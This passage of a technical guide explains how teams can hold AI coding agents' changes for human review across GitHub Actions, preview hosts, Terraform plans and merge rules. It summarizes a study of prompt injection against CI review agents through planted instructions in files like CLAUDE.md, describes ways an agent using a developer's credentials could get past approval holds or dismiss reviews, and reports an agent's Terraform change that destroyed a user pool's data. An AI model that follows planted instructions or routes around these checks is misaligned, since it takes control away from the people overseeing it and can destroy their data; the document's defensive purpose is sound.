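Claude Code on the web falls in the first row because its proxy forwards each push with the user's real GitHub token. A team that uses both Copilot and Claude Code could easily assume that the hold on Copilot's pull requests applies to all its agents.

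A colleague may also start CI on Copilot's code by accident. If someone pushes a typo fix to Copilot's branch, GitHub presumably starts CI as it does for any developer's push. The run would include Copilot's earlier commits, even if no one had read them.

#### Rules about who may start a workflow

Administrators can set stricter limits with a feature that GitHub previewed in June 2026 and has since made generally available. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, an actor rule lists the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, and an event rule lists the permitted triggers. Copilot can be a listed actor. GitHub presents this as a way to let someone contribute code without letting them run CI.

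GitHub stores these rules separately from workflow files, which an agent can edit in its own commit, and checks them before a run starts. An organization can also apply them to many repositories at once, so it doesn't have to rely on each administrator's choice about Copilot. A trial mode shows which runs a rule would have blocked.

But an actor rule can't distinguish a developer from an agent using the developer's token. It also blocks a run outright, so a team that excludes its agent needs a permitted person or account to start the tests.

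GitHub has also begun to automatically hold some runs that look suspicious, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported in August 2026. This is useful extra protection against attackers, but a well-meant script that repairs booking dates probably wouldn't look suspicious.

### Which runs have secrets

The consequences of approving a run depend on what the run can access, which varies with the trigger and where the branch is.

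| Trigger and source of the change | Which version of the workflow runs | Access by default |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork of a public repository | The pull request's version | Read-only token, no secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a branch in the repository | The pull request's version | The repository's secrets, and a token whose permissions depend on its settings and the workflow |
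| `pull_request_target` | The default branch's version | The repository's secrets and the token of the repository that receives the change |

Secrets stored in an environment have their own rules on top of these.

GitHub created `pull_request_target` for jobs that need more access than a fork's pull request normally gets, such as a test coverage report that needs packages from a private registry. The contributor can't rewrite the workflow, but if the workflow downloads and runs the contributor's code, that code gets all of the workflow's access, a vulnerability security researchers call a "pwn request."

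GitHub has closed two common routes to this mistake. Until December 2025, GitHub could take the workflow from any branch that a pull request proposed to merge into, so an attacker could choose an old branch where a vulnerable workflow had never been fixed. GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that it would always use the default branch's version instead.

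The other fix is in `actions/checkout`, the standard step for downloading a repository's code. In June 2026, GitHub released version 7, which by default blocks `pull_request_target` workflows from downloading a fork's pull request. GitHub planned to add the same protection to older supported versions in July. The protection doesn't stop a workflow from fetching the code with an ordinary `git` command or cover workflows that start from comments.

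The new check also doesn't apply to pull requests from branches in the same repository. Copilot and many other agents push to such branches, so the check wouldn't protect the tennis team from its own agent.

For an agent's branch, switching from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` mainly keeps the agent from changing the commands in `test.yml`. If one of those commands runs tests from the agent's branch, the agent's test code can still access the job's secrets, so a developer who switches triggers to avoid the approval button still has to protect those secrets.

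#### Read-only tokens

GitHub recommends `pull_request` for any workflow that doesn't need secrets or extra permissions, and a read-only token wherever possible. Two lines in `test.yml` would restrict its token:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
```

With a read-only token, the tests could read the repository but couldn't use the token to push a commit, change a release or merge a pull request. If the job also has no secrets, an approver has much less to protect.

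The restriction covers only `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so it doesn't protect a database password that the job also receives. An agent that can change workflows can also delete these lines or request write access. Read access can also be harmful if the code is private. Before August 2020, private repositories couldn't run `pull_request` workflows for forks, even with a read-only token, because someone might gain further access, as GitHub explained when it relaxed the rule.

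Many teams don't write such limits into their workflows. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) covers 9,265 workflows that use coding agents inside GitHub Actions, as of early October 2026. Most of these agents review changes or sort issues, and only about 6 percent of the workflows appeared to be for writing code. Of the workflows started by an issue or comment, 85 percent restricted who could start them, but only 19 percent stated what their token was allowed to do.

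The figures for `pull_request_target` are more worrying. Of the 327 workflows that used it, only 55 percent restricted who could start them. The others may still be safe if they never run a contributor's code. The study also covered only what the files declared, and a workflow that doesn't mention permissions might have a read-only token by default.

These numbers cover agents that CI starts. They don't measure how often teams hold agents' pull requests for approval, but they suggest that developers think about who can start an agent more often than they limit what it can do once it's running.

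### What approval doesn't limit

Once someone approves a CI run, the approval has no further effect on it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that review pull requests inside CI. The study tested workflows in which the reviewing agent starts automatically on an outsider's pull request containing planted instructions. The agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's workflows.

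The researchers left human approval out of their measurements because it only determines whether the agent starts. If a maintainer withholds approval, the agent never runs and the attack can't work. Once the maintainer approves, the run is as exposed as one that started automatically, because approval neither restricts the agent nor removes anything harmful from the change.

Approving CI on one agent's pull request may start another agent. In September 2026, a GitHub code search found roughly 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which teams often use for automated review. If the tennis repository had such a reviewer, clicking the button on Copilot's pull request could start the reviewer along with the tests.

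The most effective attacks in *GitInject* used instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. A reviewing agent normally treats these files as guidance from the repository's owners, even if the copy it reads is part of the unmerged change. An approver who checks only workflow files could miss such an attack, so changes to an agent's instructions deserve the same attention, particularly since Copilot, unlike Agentic Workflows, has no default rule against editing them. The two newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted these attacks, but Google's newest did not, so the choice of model matters but is hard to rely on.

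Limits on the CI run still apply after a human approves it. By default, the checkout step leaves the job's token on the CI machine, where later steps can find it. Adding `persist-credentials: false` to that step prevents this. In the study, this line reduced successful attacks from nine to six and didn't interfere with any of the five ordinary review tasks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. When it was combined with tighter limits on the agent's tools and the removal of Markdown files before the review, only two attacks succeeded, but one ordinary task no longer worked.

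None of these results measures how well a person spots a bad change before approving the CI run. Approvers might have rejected all of the study's malicious pull requests or none of them, depending on how carefully they looked.

### The wait for test results

While a run is on hold, the agent can't find out whether its change passes CI. Suppose Copilot's date fix breaks a test for bookings made from abroad. The failure won't appear until the developer reads the change and approves the run. Copilot can then correct the mistake, but the correction is a new push and needs another approval. Three attempts take three approvals, and each time the agent must either wait for a person or push again without CI results.

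The hold also requires developers to read a change before its tests run. Many prefer to wait until the tests pass before reading closely, since there's little point in studying code that doesn't work. This makes it tempting to approve the run without reading the change, just to see whether the tests pass.

A sensible compromise is for the approver to check only whether the code is safe to run in CI, and to leave other questions, such as whether it handles time zones correctly, until the merge review. That means reading the workflows, new packages, agent instructions and any code the tests will execute. This still takes effort for a large change, but a small fix may take only a minute.

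#### Tests in the agent's own environment

Copilot can also test its work before pushing. GitHub's *Application card* describes a temporary environment where the agent can run automated tests and linters (programs that check code for common errors). A test that deletes files can only delete those in this environment. A firewall limits where the code can connect, and GitHub destroys the environment afterwards.

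This lets Copilot fix many ordinary failures without anyone having to approve a CI run. But its sessions can't read Actions secrets, so it can't log in to the tennis service's test database unless the team gives it a separate credential. Its environment may also differ from CI's. Tests that pass there will probably pass in CI, but the repository's required tests still have to run.

#### Built-in scans

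By default, Copilot also checks its code for security problems before it finishes the pull request. According to GitHub, it analyzes the code with the CodeQL tool, searches for exposed secrets, and checks new packages for known malware and serious vulnerabilities. Copilot code review also reviews the code. These checks run without anyone approving the repository's workflows, and Copilot tries to fix the problems they find.

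The scans could catch a password that the agent had pasted into `dates.py`. They're unlikely to flag a booking on the wrong day, and they might well pass a repair script that works once and corrupts data the second time. A repository administrator can also turn the scans off.

#### A test workflow without secrets

The most thorough remedy is to make the tests safe enough to run without approval. The tennis team could stop using a shared test database and have each CI job create its own, which disappears when the job ends:

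```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    services:
      database:
        image: postgres:17
        env:
          POSTGRES_PASSWORD: for-tests-only
        ports: ["5432:5432"]
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      # (setup steps omitted)
      - run: pytest
```

The password is visible to anyone who can read the file, but it gives access only to an empty database that exists for a few minutes. If the agent's test deletes every table, the next run starts with a new database. The team would risk only some computing time and, if the repository is private, a leak of the source code.

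The approval setting for Copilot applies to the whole repository, so making this one workflow safe isn't enough reason to turn it off. `preview.yml` would also start running immediately, with the preview host's token. Before turning approval off, the team should move repository-wide secrets into environments that the agent's branch can't use, since an edited `test.yml` could reference them. It should also protect `main`, in case an edited workflow gets a token with write access.

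GitHub's March 2026 roadmap includes a feature that would make some of this easier. Teams could tie a secret to a particular workflow, and GitHub would withhold the secret if someone had modified that workflow. An agent could then no longer get the production password by editing `test.yml`. But if the original `test.yml` uses a secret, GitHub would presumably still supply it when the agent has changed only the tests, and those tests would run with access to it.

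## Preview deployments of unmerged changes

Even if the tennis team makes `test.yml` harmless, the agent's push still starts `preview.yml`. A test job ends after a few minutes, but a preview can stay up for weeks. During that time it runs with whatever credentials the application needs and responds to anyone who can open its address.

### From a push to a temporary address

Many teams leave previews to a hosting company, which watches the repository and builds each change on its own machines. Vercel's *Environments* explains that a push to any branch except the production branch creates a preview by default, as does opening a pull request. Netlify, another web host, builds one for each pull request and whenever its own coding agent changes a file. The process is much the same on both:

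1. The host downloads the commit, installs the packages it lists and runs the project's build command.
2. It puts the result at a new address and posts a link on the pull request.
3. A reviewer opens the link and uses the application.
4. A later push produces a new build. If several commits arrive during a build, Vercel skips all but the latest.
5. After someone merges or closes the pull request, the preview should disappear, though not every host removes it.

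Each preview has one address that follows the newest push and another that stays fixed to a single version. A reviewer who returns to the first address may see different code from what they reviewed earlier.

A team can also run previews itself in containers, which package an application with the software it needs. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, each pull request can have its own namespace, a named group of resources. The tennis team could run the agent's version and a database container in a namespace called `preview-57`, then delete the namespace afterwards. Laravel offers a similar hosted service that gives each pull request an isolated environment and shuts the environment down when it is idle.

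### What a reviewer can learn from a preview

The diff for the date fix is a few lines of time-zone arithmetic. In the preview, a reviewer can make a late-evening booking and see which day it appears on. They can also spot a calendar that no longer fits on a phone screen or a page that fails to load. Mintlify, which hosts documentation sites, tells reviewers to check every changed page for broken formatting, missing media and dead links, and then to check other pages, because a small edit to a configuration file can move several pages.

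Some faults won't appear in a preview deployment. A query that is fast for one reviewer may be slow when thousands of customers use it, and a nightly reminder job may never run in a preview that lasts an afternoon. Unusual records in production can also break code that works on the preview's tidier data.

A preview only partly shows the effects of migrations, which change a database's structure. Netlify applies them to each new preview, so a reviewer finds out whether a migration runs. If it deletes the wrong column, the reviewer can discard the preview's database and start again. In production, fixing the same mistake by restoring a backup could lose every booking made since the backup was taken.

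The tennis preview also never runs the agent's repair script, because only `deploy.yml` calls it. The reviewer would see late bookings on the right day and might therefore approve the whole change.

### What the preview's code can reach

As in CI, a package's install scripts can run during the build, before the preview has a URL. In August 2026, attackers published malicious versions of popular packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The install scripts in these versions stole credentials and used them to spread. *Supply-chain security*, from the monitoring project OpenTelemetry, reports that the attack affected several pull request branches in one of the project's repositories but never reached `main` or production.

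Both hosts let a team give previews different credentials from production. On Vercel, a preview normally receives only the variables marked for previews. But the first deployment of a new project is always a production deployment, even if the command specifies a preview or the commit is on another branch. An agent that tries to create a preview while setting up a project could therefore deploy unreviewed code to production with production credentials. On Netlify, importing a file of variables from the command line gives every kind of deployment the same values, so importing production's file also gives previews the production credentials.

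Vercel has a "Production only" setting for databases and other services connected through its marketplace, which disconnects previews and blocks new connections from them. Vercel recommends replacing the credentials after turning this on, presumably because earlier previews may have exposed the old ones.

Previews also need to be kept separate from production's email and payments. A preview with its own database still sends real mail if it uses production's mail credential. Setting `SEND_EMAIL=false` prevents this only as long as the agent's code checks the setting. A test key from the payment company is safer because it can't charge a real card, whatever the code does.

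### The tennis preview with two databases

Suppose the team connected previews to the production database because an empty calendar was no use to reviewers. The agent pushes its fix, and a colleague opens the preview and books court 3 for late Thursday evening.

The booking appears under Thursday, so the fix works. But the court is now taken, so customers can't book it. After the merge, the repair script will also move this booking, which is already on the right day. Anyone who can open the preview may also be able to see real customers' bookings.

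The agent could do far more damage by putting its repair in the application's startup code instead of `deploy.yml`. The preview would then move every late-evening booking in the production database every time it started, even though nobody had merged the change.

If each preview gets a new database that the script `seed.py` fills with invented bookings, the colleague can make the same booking and learn the same thing without any customer losing a court. The colleague can also run the repair script twice by hand and see the second run spoil the dates the first corrected.

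Seeded data covers only the cases someone thought to include. The agent may also be able to edit `seed.py` and could fill it with bookings that a faulty fix happens to handle correctly, so the reviewer should check whether that file has changed.

#### Copies of production data

Some services give previews real data without letting them write to the original. Netlify can copy the production database when it first creates a preview. In its example, a new feature for deleting articles has a faulty query that deletes all of them, but only from the preview's copy. The database company Neon recommends the same approach in *What are the best ways to give preview deployments on Vercel* and advises deleting the copy when the pull request closes.

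A copy of the production database is more likely than invented data to contain the unusual old booking that breaks the new code, but it also contains customers' personal details. Netlify says its coding agent "cannot access production data", but the agent has full access to its own copy, so this can only mean the production database itself. If a preview is mistakenly given working mail credentials, a test of the reminder feature could email every customer whose real address is in the copy, whereas a seeded database can use addresses that don't exist.

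### Who can open the address

For new projects, Vercel requires preview visitors to log in with an account that has access to the project, unless the team has chosen another default. The team can give outsiders access by sending them a special link. Vercel also sells password protection, which costs $20 a month per project on its Pro plan.

Netlify offers passwords as well. Its preview addresses include the pull request's number, as in `deploy-preview-42--mysitename.netlify.app`, so strangers may be able to guess them. Both hosts ask search engines not to list previews, but that doesn't stop someone who has the address from opening one.

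Automated tests often can't complete a login, so Vercel lets teams create a secret that bypasses it. The secret works on every deployment in the project until someone revokes it, and Vercel makes it available during each build. Code in an agent's commit could read the secret during the build and send it to someone else, who could then open all the project's other previews. Requiring a login doesn't restrict what a preview's code can send out.

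### Does an agent's preview need authorization?

Hosting platforms hold some preview deployments until a person authorizes them, mainly to prevent strangers' code from accessing secrets. These checks depend on who made the commit and where the branch is, so they rarely stop an agent that works inside the repository.

| Host and repository | What the host checks | Result for an agent's branch in the repository |
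|---|---|---|
| Vercel, public | Whether a pull request comes from a fork | Builds immediately, since it isn't a fork |
| Vercel, private and owned by an organization | Whether the commit's author belongs to the Vercel team | Builds if the agent commits under a member's name, or if Vercel exempts the agent |
| Netlify, public | Whether it recognizes the author as trusted | May wait if the agent has its own account |
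| Netlify, private | No sensitive variable policy available | This policy can't hold it |

The exemption lets commits by Claude Code and Cursor's agent trigger Vercel deployments without the agents being members of the team. It doesn't always work, and users have reported blocks that had nothing to do with what the code did. In March 2026, Glavin001 reported a block on the free plan in *Vercel deployment blocked for Cursor Agent co-authored commits on Hobby team*. In *Deployments blocked on Vercel*, another user traced a block to Cursor using an unexpected email address.

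Teams on Vercel's Pro plan can require an owner to approve new committers to private repositories. The owner approves the committer as a team member, so that person's later commits don't need approval. Netlify's default policy for untrusted authors is closer to a review, because the build waits for a team member to approve it. The alert in Netlify's *Deploy request pending* lists the author, the commit and its message, so the approver still has to open the diff to see what the code does.

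GitHub's hold on Copilot's workflows may not stop preview deployments either. In *Preview build on public repositories from external contributors*, a maintainer complained that Netlify built external contributors' pull requests immediately, although GitHub was set to hold their workflows for approval. Netlify was following the site's Netlify policy, which was "deploy without restrictions". A host could likewise publish Copilot's change while `test.yml` was still waiting for approval.

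#### Holding the preview

A team that wants someone to read an agent's code before it goes online usually has to arrange this itself. The tennis team runs previews from its own workflow, so it could replace the push trigger with a manual one:

```yaml
on: workflow_dispatch
```

A colleague would read the diff, select the agent's branch on GitHub and start the `preview.yml` workflow. This prevents unapproved previews only if the agent can't start or edit workflows. On Netlify, a team can turn off automatic previews for new pull requests. On Vercel, a team that has turned off automatic deployments can use the dashboard to deploy the exact commit someone read.

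The extra step can become tiresome. In *Disable external-contributor deploy approval for our workspace*, sistemas-envio-tech, a user of another host, Railway, complained that every merge into its deployment branch waited for manual approval, and asked Railway to remove the check for the whole workspace. Teams may tolerate manual previews better if they use them only for agents' changes, or only for changes that a reviewer needs to see running.

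### Publishing a preview without a merge

Some hosts let a person make a preview the live site without merging it. On Vercel, selecting "Promote to Production" rebuilds the preview with the production environment variables and points the public address to it. The agent's commit goes live while its pull request is still open, so a rule that requires approval before merging never applies.

By default, Netlify also lets a person publish a preview directly, and lets people or agents deploy to production through its command-line tool or API. Netlify's *Enforce Git-based workflows for production deploys* (2025) announced a setting, added in October 2025, that accepts production deployments only from a push to the production branch. Agents can still create previews with the setting on. A team that relies on merge approval should turn it on, since an agent with a developer's Netlify credentials could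 otherwise deploy to production without going through the repository.

### Clean-up and cost

On Laravel's service, closing a pull request removes its preview environment. On Netlify, the preview stays available until someone deletes the deployment or Netlify deletes it automatically. Each version also has a permanent address that keeps showing its original contents. If the agent's first version showed customers' phone numbers and its second hid them, the numbers would still be online at the first version's address.

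A team that runs its own previews has to write the clean-up. For the Kubernetes setup, a workflow could delete the namespace when the pull request closes:

```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [closed]
jobs:
  remove:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      # (cluster login omitted)
      - run: kubectl delete namespace preview-${{ github.event.number }}
```

Deleting previews when their pull requests close would miss some. A merge conflict blocks `pull_request` workflows, so closing a pull request with an unresolved conflict could leave its preview running. Previews of branches that never had a pull request would also stay up. A nightly job that deletes any preview older than a few days would catch both, and would limit how long a forgotten copy of customer data stays online.

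Agents that push often also increase costs, because each push can start a build and each preview may need its own database. On Vercel, committers with permission to change the build machine setting can select a faster class of machine, called Turbo, by including text in a commit message. An agent that commits as a developer with that permission could presumably select Turbo at the team's expense.

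## Dry-run plans for infrastructure and data

A preview lets a reviewer try the application, but it doesn't run `terraform apply`, so it can't show what a change would do to the production servers and database. Terraform can list those effects before it makes any changes. The tennis team never sees the list in time to act on it, because `deploy.yml` uses the `-auto-approve` flag.

### Plan and apply

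Terraform keeps a record of every resource it manages, such as a server, a database or a network rule. This record is the state. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a manual page from the company that makes Terraform, `terraform plan` does three things by default:

1. It reads the live resources and updates its copy of the state to match.
2. It compares the state with the configuration, the files in the repository that describe what should exist.
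3. It lists the actions that would make the live resources match the configuration.

Some teams skip the first step with `-refresh=false` to save time, which can make the plan incomplete or wrong.

Terraform doesn't carry out the actions listed in a plan until `terraform apply` runs. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* strongly recommends that a person review each production plan before then. It advises using automatic approval only for non-critical infrastructure, which would exclude a database that holds every customer's bookings.

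### A rename that deletes the database

Suppose the agent also tidies the Terraform files while it fixes the dates. The production database has the vague label `main`, so the agent changes it:

```diff
-resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
+resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
```

The label is only the name that the Terraform files use for the database, and a reviewer would probably take the edit for harmless cleanup. But Terraform recognizes a resource by its type and label. As HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains, Terraform treats a new label as an instruction to destroy the old resource and create another. The plan, shortened, would look like this:

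```
  # aws_db_instance.bookings will be created
  + resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
      + address             = (known after apply)
      + db_name             = "tennis"
    }

  # aws_db_instance.main will be destroyed
  # (because aws_db_instance.main is not in configuration)
  - resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      - db_name             = "tennis" -> null
      - skip_final_snapshot = true -> null
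    }

  # (update to the application version omitted)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A normal release of the tennis service changes only the application version, so the last line of the plan usually ends with "0 to destroy". A reviewer who sees "1 to destroy" should look for the entry marked with minus signs. In this plan, that entry is the production database, and `skip_final_snapshot = true` means that AWS would delete it without taking a final backup. The new database would have the same name but contain none of the bookings.

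The agent can keep the new label if it adds a `moved` block:

```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.bookings
}
```

The next plan then reports that the database has moved, and the count returns to "0 to destroy".

Changing certain settings also replaces a resource. Terraform marks these replacements with `-/+` and the words "must be replaced". A reviewer who searched only for those words would miss the rename, which appears as two separate entries. In the forum post *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user reports that adding one line to encrypt an existing database produced a plan that would destroy it. The user asked for help instead of applying the plan.

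*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by an agent in one of the 20,574 sessions it examined. A developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's Terraform changes replaced the Cognito user pool, where AWS stores an application's accounts, and the developer lost existing users' data. A later change would have deleted the pool again, but an error alerted the developer in time. Damage this serious was rare in the study, and about 90 percent of the problems only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust.

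Replacements like these may be a common risk in agents' cleanup work. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) used an AI model to label changes in public pull requests for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* The model labeled 15.2 percent of agents' refactorings as able to destroy or replace a resource that holds data, although a refactoring shouldn't alter what a team has deployed. The figure was 25.3 percent for migrations to another platform or tool and 27.9 percent for removals. These estimates are tentative because the model worked from diffs and the researchers had only three positive cases to check this label against. Across all types of change, the share was higher for humans (8.5 percent) than for agent work submitted under other accounts (4.5 percent) or pull requests openly attributed to an agent (1.6 percent).

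### Applying the plan that someone read

Suppose a reviewer approves a plan on Monday that changes only the application version. That evening the service slows down, and a colleague doubles the size of the database by hand in the AWS console. On Tuesday, `deploy.yml` runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, which makes a new plan and applies it without anyone reading it. Because the database is now larger than the configuration specifies, Terraform shrinks it again.

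To avoid this, the workflow can save the plan and apply the saved file:

```yaml
- run: terraform plan -input=false -out=tfplan
# a person reads the plan before the next command runs
- run: terraform apply -input=false tfplan
```

Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when `terraform apply` is given a saved plan file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the file as approval, even if the plan deletes resources. The pause for human approval therefore has to come from the automation service, for example through required reviewers on a separate apply job.

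Separate jobs usually run on separate machines, so the workflow has to copy the plan between them. HashiCorp advises archiving the whole working directory and unpacking it at the same path, on the same operating system and with the same plugin versions. The plan file needs protection during the transfer because it contains secrets in plain text, including values that Terraform hides when it prints the plan.

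#### Stale plans

Terraform will not apply a saved plan if the state has changed since it made the plan. Each version of the state has a serial number, which goes up whenever Terraform saves a new version, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same throughout the state's history. In the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, apparentlymart explained that Terraform copies both values into the plan file and, before applying the plan, checks that they exactly match those in the latest state.

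If two agents' changes each have a saved plan made at serial 41, applying the first raises the serial to 42. Terraform then rejects the second plan as stale, and someone has to make a new one and read it. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time, which avoids wasted reviews but makes agents' changes wait.

A plan can go stale without any change in the cloud account. The discussion *Showing what has changed on stale plan* gives the example of someone importing an existing resource into the state. It also suggests shortening the second review by printing the old and new plans as text and comparing them with `diff`.

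The check can also miss a real change, because it covers only the state. When the colleague resized the database by hand, the state's serial stayed the same, so Terraform would still have applied Monday's saved plan. That would have been fine here, since the plan didn't change the database. A week-old plan may be less safe, even if Terraform accepts it.

### Plans on pull requests

Reviewers are more likely to read a plan if it appears next to the diff. A workflow can run `terraform plan` for each commit on a pull request and post the output there. HashiCorp calls these "throwaway" plans because the team never applies them. After the merge, the workflow makes a new plan from `main`, and the reviewer should check that one too.

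HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, plans again when someone merges into the team's chosen branch. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* says that the run then waits for a person to confirm it, unless the team has turned on auto-apply. With auto-apply on, if someone has changed the infrastructure by hand since the pull request's plan, Terraform could take actions that nobody approved.

Atlantis, which runs Terraform commands from pull request comments, can apply a change before it is merged. It runs on the team's own server, posts each plan as a comment and saves the plan file. When someone comments `atlantis apply`, it applies that file. A rule that only protects `main` can't prevent this, just as it can't prevent someone from promoting a preview on Vercel.

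Atlantis can optionally require approval before an apply. Without that requirement, an agent that can post comments might be able to apply its own change. GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments*, written for the company's own staff, requires a pull request to be approved and ready to merge before an apply. The guide's settings let a repository override only whether to delete the branch after merging, so an agent couldn't remove these requirements with its own commit.

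### Planning can run an agent's code

Making a Terraform plan is riskier than reading one, because Terraform needs credentials to read the cloud account and runs some of the change's code while it plans. It reaches each cloud through a provider, a plugin that it downloads and runs. A configuration can also contain an `external` data source, which starts a program and reads its output. A malicious provider or `external` data source could steal the credentials during `terraform plan`.

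Atlantis' *Security* warns that requiring approval before an apply isn't enough to stop a malicious pull request. By default, Atlantis starts planning before anyone has read the diff. It also takes its `atlantis.yaml` file, which can contain custom commands, from the pull request's branch.

The tennis team therefore needs to be as careful with a plan on the agent's branch as with a CI run. The simplest precaution is for a person to read the diff before starting the plan. The *Security* page also suggests installing approved providers on the server in advance and blocking the server's outgoing connections, or checking the change for forbidden providers and data sources before Terraform starts.

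The team can also give the planning job read-only cloud credentials. A malicious plan then can't delete the database, but it may still read secrets, since the state often contains passwords. HashiCorp warns that anyone who can submit a pull request can discover the secret values a workflow passes to Terraform.

### What a plan leaves out

Some values don't exist until Terraform creates a resource, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" in their place. This hardly matters for a database's address. But if a permission policy refers to a resource that doesn't exist yet, the plan may show those words in place of the whole policy, and the reviewer has to read the configuration to find out what the policy allows.

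Unknown values can also make a plan look worse than it is. If the database's user name comes from another resource that is changing, Terraform may be unable to determine whether the name will stay the same. A new user name would require a new database, so Terraform plans a replacement that might be unnecessary.

A plan covers only what Terraform manages, so `repair_dates.py` doesn't appear in it. Moving the script into Terraform wouldn't help much. Terraform can use `local-exec` to run a command when it creates a resource, but the printed plan lists only the new resource, not the command.

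A plan can also be too long to read carefully. In the study by Barrak and colleagues, the median infrastructure pull request changed 302 lines when only its commits revealed an agent's involvement, compared with 71 lines for people's pull requests. Plans can be much longer than diffs because one edited line may affect dozens of resources. HashiCorp advises splitting large configurations into smaller ones that a team can apply separately. If the tennis database had its own configuration, a plan for an application release couldn't include deleting the database.

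Even a short plan that runs without errors may describe the wrong infrastructure. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested AI models on 186 Terraform tasks. Each answer had to pass `terraform validate`, which looks for errors in the files, then `terraform plan`, then a policy that checked whether the configuration met the request. On its first attempts, GPT-5.4 failed validation on 28 tasks, planning on 14 and the policy check on 28. About a fifth of the configurations that produced a plan failed the policy check. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the policies tested only arbitrary names. The tasks asked for new infrastructure, so they couldn't show how often a model would destroy something that already existed.

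The apply can also fail after a successful plan, for example because the cloud account has reached a limit. Terraform doesn't undo the steps it has finished, so production can end up partly changed. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the success of actual deployments using CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. Claude 3.5 succeeded on the first attempt in 30.2 percent of cases and Claude 3.7 in 26.8 percent. With repeated feedback, both reached 98 percent. Those models are now old, but the improvement is a good reason to let an agent see the errors from its plans, provided the planning job is safe to run.

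### Automatic checks on plans

If every release needs someone to read a plan, reviewers will mostly read plans that change one version number. A team can let a program pass those and send the rest to a person. Terraform can convert a saved plan into structured data, which a short command can check:

```bash
terraform show -json tfplan |
  jq -e 'all(.resource_changes[].change.actions[]; . != "delete")'
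```

The command succeeds only if the plan deletes nothing. It catches the renamed database, and also replacements, because Terraform records each one as a deletion and a creation. The workflow should apply the plan automatically only when the command succeeds. If the command finds a deletion or crashes, the workflow should hold the plan for a person to review.

The rule may need exceptions. On ECS, Amazon's service for running containers, Terraform releases a new version by replacing a resource called a task definition. Every release would contain a deletion, and reviewers might get used to approving deletions without looking. The team could exempt task definitions while still stopping for deletions of databases, storage and user accounts.

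Some dangerous plans delete nothing. Barrak and colleagues estimated that 24.1 percent of agents' additions to existing infrastructure broadened permissions. The tennis team should therefore also hold plans that change access rights or open the network. This rule needs to stop plans with unknown values too, because a plan that shows "(known after apply)" could pass a check for only known bad values. Unknown values can also cause false alarms, and Jouini had to correct some in the benchmark's policies.

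Agents do better when they can read the policies. Jouini gave GPT-4o several attempts at each task, with error messages in between, and 14 tasks still ended in a policy failure. When the model could see the policy text, 11 of those 14 passed. But the agent shouldn't be able to change the policy in the same commit as the infrastructure. The team can keep the policy in a separate repository or on the server that runs the checks.

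### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has two similar commands. `kubectl diff` compares the live settings with the ones a change would produce. `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` sends the change to the cluster, which validates it and runs its usual admission checks but doesn't save the result. These checks can catch a misspelled or forbidden setting. Neither command starts the new containers, so neither would reveal that an application crashes on startup.

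A server-side dry run needs the same permissions as the real change, so read-only credentials won't work. The team should instead run the command from a job that uses only the agent's configuration files, or try the change on a test cluster.

### Rehearsing a database change

A database has no equivalent of `terraform plan` that lists every row a script would alter. The closest substitute is to run the migration or script on a recent copy of the production data and report how long it took, which tables it locked and how many rows it changed.

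The report for `repair_dates.py` should cover two runs. A correct script would move no bookings on the second run, because the first would already have fixed the dates. If the agent's script moves 412 bookings on the first run and the same 412 on the second, a reviewer can see the fault from those two numbers without reading the code.

Some teams rehearse the script on the production database, inside a transaction that they roll back at the end. This avoids making a copy, but the script can still lock tables that customers are using. PostgreSQL can undo most changes to a table's structure this way, but MySQL makes many of them permanent immediately.

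A rehearsal can go out of date just as a plan can, and the database won't reject the script as stale. The team can have the script first count the bookings it is about to move, and stop before changing anything in production if the number is far from 412.

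## Requiring approval before an agent's change is merged

In the tennis repository, a merge into `main` starts `deploy.yml`, so whoever approves the merge decides what customers will use a few minutes later. That person may already have seen the calendar in a preview and the server changes in a dry-run plan, but no further approval is required after the merge.

GitHub doesn't require anyone to approve a change before it's merged unless the team sets a rule. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, requiring a pull request doesn't by itself require anyone to approve it. An agent with a developer's credentials could open a pull request and merge it seconds later.

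### Approvals and later commits

The basic rule sets how many people with write access must approve a pull request before anyone can merge it. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so requiring even one approval stops an agent using a developer's account from merging its work alone.

A reviewer who objects can request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. However, GitHub's *About protected branches* notes that anyone with write access can dismiss the review if the reviewer is unavailable. An agent using a developer's credentials could presumably do this too, so a team should restrict who can dismiss reviews.

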